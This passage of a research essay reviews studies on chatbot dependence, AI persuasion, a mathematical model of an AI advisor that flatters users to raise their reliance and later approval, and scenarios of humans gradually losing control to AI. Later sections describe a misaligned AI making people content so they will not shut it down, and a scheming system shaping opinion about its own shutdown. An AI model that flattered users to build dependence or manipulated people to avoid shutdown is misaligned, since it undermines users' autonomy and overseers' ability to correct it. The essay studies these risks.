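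The change may also come from a shift in who leaves ratings. Suppose 400 of 1,000 ratings are complaints about basic mistakes and 30 concern conversations with potential for distortion. If a better model halves the complaints and nothing else changes, the total number of ratings falls to 800 and the share of those 30 rises from 3 to 3.75 per cent, even though people use the chatbot as before. The researchers could not determine how much each cause contributed.

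### Experiments on persuasion

Unlike transcripts, randomised experiments can show what users would have believed if they had never talked to an AI system such as Claude. The largest recent ones concern political persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

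The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. Among people who had at first opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

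The advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information AI systems can supply. They wrote about 294 words per message with almost no delay, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. An AI system restricted to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

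In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. An AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence relative to the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, 2,782 people from the political experiments rated the policies again. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI system nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

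These are good reasons to think that a chatbot can change what people believe, at least for a while. But the researchers had told the AI systems to persuade, whereas the users in the Claude study were mostly looking for agreement. We also can't learn much about habitual use from the persuasion experiments, because they tested single conversations. Someone who consults a chatbot every day is influenced again before the last effect has worn off, and we don't know whether the effects add up.

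### Using a chatbot day after day

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. To test whether personalisation matters, they gave one group's chatbot summaries of the earlier conversations and another's a profile based on a questionnaire. The third group's chatbot was given no information about the user.

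Personalisation had less effect than repeated use. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, found it more competent and useful, and became more inclined to take its advice. By the end, they were more comfortable asking it for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. People in two of the groups had also become less comfortable asking humans, but those in the third group, whose chatbot used a profile, had not.

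The study also measured self-efficacy, people's confidence that they can handle things themselves, and found no difference between the groups at the end. But everyone used a chatbot, so this doesn't show whether using one affects self-efficacy. Comparing people with their own earlier answers has a similar weakness, because a week of answering questions about relationships may change someone's answers even without a chatbot. Five days is also very short compared with the decades over which people learned the low expectations described in earlier sections.

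In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants decided over repeated trials whether to delegate a task to an AI system. They delegated more when they believed the system was accurate and less when they were confident in their own judgment. So if long use of a chatbot made people less confident in their judgment, we would expect them to delegate more.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) asked young adults about their use of chatbots, and one participant reported feeling a need to consult a chatbot before making a decision. This report can't establish what caused the dependence. Using a chatbot may have made this person indecisive, but indecisive people also have more reason to use chatbots.

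### The loop between approval and training

Companies train chatbots partly on people's reactions to them, which could turn a user's taste for deferring into a feature of the product. The loop would work as follows:

1. Users approve of replies that let them defer.
2. The company trains its model to produce replies that users approve of.
3. The new model gives more replies of that kind.
4. Users defer more, and approve of the results.

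The ratings in the Claude study provide evidence about the first step. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations with signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted, probably because people who believe something false don't realise it. Ratings were well below average when there were signs of actual distortion in value judgments or actions, unsurprisingly, since the main sign the researchers could look for was regret.

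Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that told her to think for herself, so the ratings don't show that people gave a thumbs up because they had been able to defer. An experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing this. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again than people whose chatbot was not sycophantic. They also felt more certain that they had been in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship.

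To examine the second step, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that learns to predict which replies people prefer and then scores a chatbot's replies during training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that were likely to draw out disempowering replies, such as a user asking to be told what to do. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and compared the replies the preference model scored highest with replies picked at random. There was little difference in how often the two were disempowering, so this preference model neither pushed Claude towards such replies nor discouraged them.

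| Step | What researchers have measured |
| --- | --- |
| Users approve of deferring | Higher ratings in real use, and higher ratings of sycophantic replies in an experiment |
| Approval shapes training | One preference model, which had no clear leaning on artificial prompts |
| The new model invites more deference | Not measured, because the rise during 2025 has several possible causes |
| Users defer more | People became more willing to take advice over five days, but with no retraining of the chatbot |

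The evidence is therefore strongest for the two ends of the loop, where people use the product, and weakest for the middle, where companies use people's approval to train a new model. Companies also train chatbots on written principles and artificial examples, which could weaken or break the loop.

### A model of influence through advice

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a mathematical paper from August 2026, works out when a loop like this would pay. It concerns an AI advisor that can only talk, so that its user is always free to ignore it. The main variable is her reliance, ε, the fraction of the time that she does what the advisor says. The rest of the time, she does what she would have done anyway. After each message, her reliance becomes

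(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how strongly the message encourages it. The second term shrinks as ε grows, because a person who already follows most of the advice has little independence left to lose.

The advisor's reward is the user's approval. She approves more of an answer when it is good and when she relies more on the advisor, because she then second-guesses it less. In each round the advisor can give either the most helpful answer, which leaves her reliance unchanged, or a flattering one, which is slightly less useful but increases her reliance. Flattery therefore lowers her approval now and raises it later. Whether flattery increases the advisor's overall reward depends on its patience, meaning how much weight it gives to approval in the next round relative to this one.

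In one of Oberman's examples, flattery lowers approval by 0.1 units, η is 0.1, reliance never fades, and approval rises by one unit as reliance goes from 0 to 1. Suppose patience is 0.55, so that each round counts for 55 per cent as much as the one before. The first flattering message raises reliance from 0 to 0.10. That adds 0.10 to approval in every later round, for a discounted total of 0.10 × (0.55 + 0.55² + …), or about 0.122.

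| Flattering message | Reliance afterwards | Cost now | Value of later approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.122 |
| Second | 0.19 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Third | 0.27 | 0.100 | 0.099 |

The best strategy is to flatter twice and then give helpful answers forever. With a patience of 0.45, even the first flattering message would recover only 0.082, so the best strategy would be never to flatter. A small change in how much the future counts can therefore determine whether the advisor flatters, even if the user and the approval she gives are otherwise the same. The length of the relationship can also determine this. In another example, where reliance grows more slowly, flattery is never worthwhile if the system's memory of the user is wiped every 15 rounds, but it is if the memory lasts 16.

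A reliance of 0.19 means that the user can count on getting her own way only 81 per cent of the time if the advisor turns against her. This is true even if the advisor always recommends what she would have done anyway. She would then lose nothing she could notice and have no reason to complain, but she would be less able to resist if the advice changed. Oberman also shows that a safety check at launch can miss the problem, since a user who ignores the advisor on the first day may rely on it heavily a year later.

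The model's numbers are invented, and its result depends on assumptions that researchers have only begun to test. Akbulut's participants found the chatbot more useful as they became more willing to take its advice, which fits the assumption that reliance raises approval. The Claude ratings fit less well with the assumption that flattery lowers approval at first. If flattering replies get higher ratings straight away, flattery would gain approval in even the shortest relationship, and wiping the memory every 15 rounds would not remove the incentive. The preference model, however, showed no clear leaning, which suggests that flattery neither gained nor lost much approval in training.

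### What users want for themselves

None of these studies measured whether people's aspirations fall when they use AI, or whether they come to approve of having less control. Oberman deliberately leaves out changes in what the user wants. The Claude study was also poorly suited to detect such changes, because it relied largely on users' regret to identify distorted value judgments and actions. A man who once cared about finding his own words for a love letter but no longer sees the point has nothing to regret, so his conversation would look the same as that of someone who had never cared.

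High ratings are just as ambiguous. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings might reflect a lasting human desire to defer. A user may give a high rating because she values the time she saves and will go on valuing it whatever happens, or because she has stopped trusting herself to decide.

The closest evidence comes from questions that Akbulut and colleagues asked before and after the five days. People became more accepting of telling chatbots intimate things and, to a lesser extent, of seeking friendship and care from them. They became only slightly more accepting of seeking advice from them. These changes in what people consider normal could be an early step towards approving of dependence. But a person who thinks it is fine to ask a chatbot for advice may still want the final say, and may ask because she wants to run her life better.

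Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably help form people's preferences, because people work out what they want partly by using the tools around them. They distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and basic values. The experiments described here mostly measured opinions on particular policies and reactions to a chatbot, so they provide little evidence about long-term commitments or basic values. Kanwal and Tran propose a way of thinking about such changes but don't report an experiment that detects them.

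Even a user who had come to like deferring to an AI would not necessarily have an adaptive preference, since she still has other options, such as writing her own letters. That would change if she lost the skill through disuse, or if her employer or bank stopped dealing with people who don't use an AI system. To test whether chatbot use changes what people want, researchers could randomly assign people to use a chatbot for personal decisions for a year or to go without one. They would ask both groups at the start and the end what they hoped to achieve and which decisions they wanted to make themselves. They could then take the chatbot away and see which decisions its users were glad to have back.

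## Whether people would come to accept losing control to AI

Someone who dislikes what a chatbot is doing to her judgment can stop using it. She would find it much harder to leave a society in which AI systems ran the companies, government offices and newspapers, because the systems' decisions would affect her even if she never consulted one.

### What losing control would mean

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people lose the capacity to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Power over someone doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who controls players'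 training with their consent and for their own good.

People are most likely to accept disenfranchisement. Incapacitated people would lack things they need every day, and the German data on poverty suggest that most of them would stay unhappy about it. Disenfranchised people might have all of those things. Bales imagines AI systems that leave humanity most of the Earth's resources and use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation in which people have no say.

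AI systems might also shape what people want. Bales doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. If AI systems had formed every voter's opinions, elections would still decide who governed. So what people want could change before they lose control, making them willing to hand it over, or afterwards, reconciling them to the loss.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. By that standard, a society can give AI systems a goal and stay in control as long as it can later change that goal. If it can't, it has lost control, even if the systems faithfully pursue what it once asked for.

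### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. Governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI systems can do more of these things, institutions will need people less and have less reason to respond to them.

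Suppose a government collects 90 per cent of its revenue from human workers, who could cut off that revenue with a general strike. If AI companies come to provide 80 per cent of the revenue, the same strike threatens at most 20 per cent. Everyone can still vote, but the government risks much less by ignoring the voters. It risks even less if it no longer needs human soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

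Losing control in one area could cause people to lose it in another. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for laws that favour it, and AI-written news can make those laws seem sensible. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may get richer while AI systems gain most of the influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet their basic needs. It is much easier to imagine people being content with relative disempowerment.

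Governments are often afraid to cut pensions, even though retired people do little paid work. This is a reason to doubt that influence depends so heavily on being needed. But retired people vote alongside workers who expect to retire one day, and the state depends on those workers. So we can't learn much from retired people about how a government would treat a population it didn't need at all.

The scenario also depends on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI remains bad at some essential kind of work, the people who do that work will keep their leverage.

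### Why a cultural loss might go unnoticed

People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that they may not notice a loss of influence over culture, because culture shapes what they want and what they think is worth protecting. If AI changes the culture, it also changes the standards people would use to judge that change.

Sahoo describes three ways people could come to accept losing control to AI. AI systems could produce most stories, music and analysis, choose which of these reach an audience, and replace the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they believe. The third would probably weaken resistance the most, since Scott thought subordinate people develop their hidden ideas by talking to each other.

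The argument is conceptual, and it probably overstates how hard such a loss would be to notice. Cultures change unevenly, so older people, religious minorities and foreigners would keep different standards and could complain. Sahoo's closest precedent is social media, where algorithms already choose much of what people see. People have noticed this and argued about it for years.

Sahoo's definition of memetic capture also includes people's failure to notice it. If complaints only show that capture is incomplete, and contentment shows that it has succeeded, no opinion survey could count against the theory. Sahoo therefore proposes an index that doesn't depend on what people say. One part measures the share of people's social time spent with other people. Someone who spends 30 hours a week with people and 10 with AI systems would score 0.75.

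This resembles Sen's decision to count living women instead of asking women whether they were satisfied. But a low score isn't necessarily a loss, because some people may have good reasons for preferring the AI's company. Another part of the index can miss real losses because it divides the diversity of AI-generated culture by that of human culture. If both fall by half, the score stays the same, much as the Calcutta widow's standard of health may have fallen along with her health. Sahoo acknowledges that the minimum score would then need recalibrating.

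### From losing influence to accepting the loss

Put together, these ideas suggest an argument that people would come to accept losing control:

1. People lose effective influence over the institutions that shape their lives.
2. They don't notice the loss, or they think it is unavoidable.
3. Their desires or beliefs adjust, so that they no longer want the influence back or no longer think they should have it.
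4. Enough people adjust that no effective resistance remains.
5. The change lasts.

If each of the five steps had a 70 per cent chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance of all five happening would be about 17 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows that an argument can be unlikely to hold even if every step is plausible.

The second step covers two different situations. Someone who hasn't noticed a loss may object as soon as she learns of it, as the women in Andhra Pradesh did about their water. Someone who thinks a loss is unavoidable may always resent it. Brandt and colleagues found that people of low status saw the social order as less legitimate if they expected it to last. Early attitudes to AI look similar. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions on AI, most Americans expected companies to develop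 superhuman AI, yet just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe.

The third step has the least direct evidence, because Oberman's model doesn't include it and none of the chatbot studies in the last section measured it.

The fifth step would require more than contentment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have also permanently lost any realistic means of regaining influence. If contented people could still switch the systems off, they or their grandchildren might later decide to. The danger is that contented people would let their means of regaining influence decay, for example by no longer training anyone to run a power grid without AI.

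### Whether the historical processes would carry over

#### Closed options

Sour grapes could matter here only if people were frustrated at losing their say in how institutions work. Many already think they have little say, so they might not feel much frustration. The process seems more likely when people can no longer get particular jobs. An illustrator whose clients have all switched to AI may decide that drawing for money was always tedious.

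#### Lower expectations across generations

In West Bengal, girls' ambitions rose after women had led the village council for two terms. Ambitions could fall among children who never see a human judge, editor or chief executive. They might value fairness and prosperity as much as anyone but never think of governing as something people do.

For this to happen, AI systems would have to hold nearly all such positions for decades, and children would have to regard the people who once held them as too remote to be examples. The second condition would be hard to meet, because children would still see people in charge in books, films and any countries that had human leaders.

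Young people have not become more accepting of AI so far, at least in the United States. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. In Russia, Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reported an online poll in which 49 per cent of adults under 30 thought fears of AI escaping human control were justified, compared with 68 per cent of those over 60. Neither result directly tests whether people come to accept losing control to AI, because all the respondents grew up in societies run by humans.

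#### Belief in human inferiority

The belief that Dalits are less able than Brahmins is false, and evidence can correct it. But AI systems may in fact be better than people at many tasks, and could become better at most of them, so someone who believes this hasn't necessarily internalized anything oppressive.

She would have done so if she concluded that people therefore shouldn't have a say. Being worse at something doesn't remove a person's right to decide about it. A surgeon knows more about an operation than the patient does, but the patient can still refuse it. Even a perfect forecaster of unemployment and inflation couldn't settle how much of one a country should accept to reduce the other, because that also depends on what its people care about.

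Believing that humans are inferior would lead people to accept AI control only if many of them went from thinking "AI decides better" to thinking "we have no right to decide". Few Americans seem to have done so. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), only 3 per cent wanted to rely on AI alone to read their medical scans if it had proved more accurate than a human, while 81 per cent wanted both AI and a human. Some respondents may have doubted that AI was more accurate, so the poll doesn't show that they were defending a right to decide.

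Frequent users of AI seem to feel that they understand it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 82 per cent of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, compared with 59 per cent of all adults. Yet on a test of twelve statements about AI, daily users got 49 per cent right and the whole sample got 48 per cent.

#### Bargains

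Bargained compliance needs the fewest new assumptions. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who refuse to use AI to be at a disadvantage. A lawyer who drafts everything herself will lose clients to one who drafts with AI, even if both would prefer a profession in which nobody used it.

Countries may face the same problem. Suppose two countries each get a payoff of 10 if both slow down AI development and 7 if both race. If only one races, it gets 12 and the other gets 3. Whatever one country does, the other does better by racing, so both race and get 7. Americans seem to feel this conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a September poll in which people wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

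Such a bargain would last only if people kept receiving something in return. The women Kandiyoti described provided work and sons, and even slaveholders needed their slaves' labour. If AI-run institutions needed nothing from people, they would have less reason to keep providing benefits. People might comply at first because the benefits were good, and later find that they could no longer demand them.

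#### Pretence

Americans currently seem quite willing to tell pollsters that they distrust AI companies, so pretence explains little about attitudes there today.

That could change if governments or employers used AI to monitor private conversations. Douglass's masters had to send spies to find out what slaves thought, while an AI system could read millions of messages at once. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed citizens who have lost their economic value and can exert influence only through activism. Governments that restricted civil liberties might then have an advantage over those that didn't. The citizens would look content in public without having accepted their loss of control. Their children might then come to believe what they heard people say in public, as Kuran argued.

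### Drift and deliberate shaping

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which people can lose control to AI without anyone planning or wanting it. For example, a company trains its chatbot to please users, a ministry replaces its clerks with AI, and readers choose the stories they enjoy most. Together, these choices may leave people with less influence and less interest in having it.

A misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with what people want, might deliberately make people content. According to Bales, an AI system could seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from threatening it, for example by shutting it down. Contented people are less of a threat, and persuading them might be safer for the system than using force.

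These reasons apply only to a system that is powerful enough to control people but could still benefit from their work or be harmed by their anger, which might not be true of a very powerful one. The system would also need goals that extend far into the future and over much of the world. A system whose only goal is to give good advice about a single share trade would gain nothing from a docile public. Bales considers the existing arguments for expecting such powerful and ambitious systems speculative.

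Drift and deliberate shaping would probably leave different evidence. If users' preferences are drifting, the changes should follow commercial incentives and differ between companies that train their systems differently. A scheming system would have most reason to influence opinions that affect its own power, such as whether people should be able to shut it down, even if this earned its developer nothing. Changing what companies reward in training could stop the drift, but might only teach a scheming system to be more careful.

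### Control could be lost without acceptance

Many of the dominated people described in earlier sections obeyed without believing that they should. Heath's collective action problem could keep a whole population from resisting even if everyone knew what they were losing. People might also depend on AI systems for food, money and medicine, and be afraid to turn them off. So people could lose control to AI even if the third step of the argument is false.

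Acceptance still affects whether people would take control back. Enslaved people who had never accepted slavery left quickly when the Union army made it possible. If AI systems failed, or a treaty made it safe for every country to slow down, a resentful population would probably use the opportunity to regain control, while a contented one might rebuild the same arrangement.

### What people say about AI now

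Surveys show much more concern about AI than contentment with it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in October that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published a week earlier, 86 per cent of respondents supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. This year, even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown.

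This is good evidence that people can see the danger in advance, which weakens the claim that losing control would itself keep people from noticing the loss. It is weaker evidence about what would happen later, because people who worry about a loss they expect could still get used to it once it had happened. The share who think AI is moving too fast also hasn't clearly grown. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63 per cent in February.

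Some people are already resigned. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". About four in ten Americans trust neither main party on AI. In a CBS News poll, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, doubts about the government were common in every age group. People like Theusch haven't accepted losing control, but their lack of hope may lead them to act as if they had.

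Some evidence also suggests that people are growing more comfortable with AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that worry about AI has fallen over three years, though about four in ten people still worry, and that the heaviest users are the most optimistic. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found negative views of AI among 34 per cent of heavy users, 47 per cent of light users and 46 per cent of non-users. Heavy users may have adapted to AI, liked it from the start, or actually benefited from it. A survey that followed the same people from before they first used AI could distinguish between the first two explanations.

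### When contentment would be warranted

People often hand over decisions without losing anything important. Airline passengers, for example, don't want to fly the plane. If AI systems made better decisions about traffic or tax collection, a person who was glad to be rid of the work would not be making a mistake.

Many people already distinguish between kinds of delegation to AI. In a Pew survey reported in CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*, more than half of American adults were open to AI analysing scans and test results under a professional's supervision, but 41 per cent didn't want it to make a diagnosis on its own.

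Contentment seems warranted when the systems do well by the standards of the people they serve, when people can check this independently, and when they can take the decisions back. The last condition is the most disputed. Someone who cares only about results might give up the power to take decisions back if people were likely to misuse it. But she would have to be confident that the systems would stay good and that people would never want something different, and few arrangements in history would have deserved that much confidence.

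Letting people decide doesn't fully settle the question. Sahoo accepts that a community might choose, through a fair process, to let AI take over much of its culture, and thinks others should respect that choice while preserving the means to reverse it. Bales adds that if AI systems deserved moral consideration and greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have most of the influence. That wouldn't mean people should create such a society.

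### Telling an adapted desire from a good bargain

A person who has made a good bargain with AI and one whose desires have adapted might both say they are happy to let AI decide. Several observations could help tell them apart.

| What researchers could observe | If she has struck a good bargain | If her desires have adapted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When her approval rose | After the AI's decisions improved her life | After her alternatives disappeared, even if nothing improved |
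| How she talks about the control she gave up | It was worth having, but she got more for it | It was never worth having |
| What she does when refusing AI becomes cheap | She reconsiders, and takes back decisions she values more than the convenience | She shows little interest, at least at first |
| What she does when the AI's decisions get worse | She complains or looks for an alternative | She lowers her idea of a good decision |
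| Whether she would pay a little to keep a human override | Yes, because she may need it | No, because she can't imagine using it |

No single row is decisive, because a woman with a very good bargain might leave the override to others, and one who has given up hope might still say that control was worth having. The first row would be the most useful if AI reached different towns or professions at different times, as cable television reached Indian villages. Researchers could then see whether approval followed the benefits or the loss of alternatives. Before AI takes decisions over, they would need to record which ones people want to make for themselves, but most of the 2026 polls measure how worried people are and how fast they think development should go.
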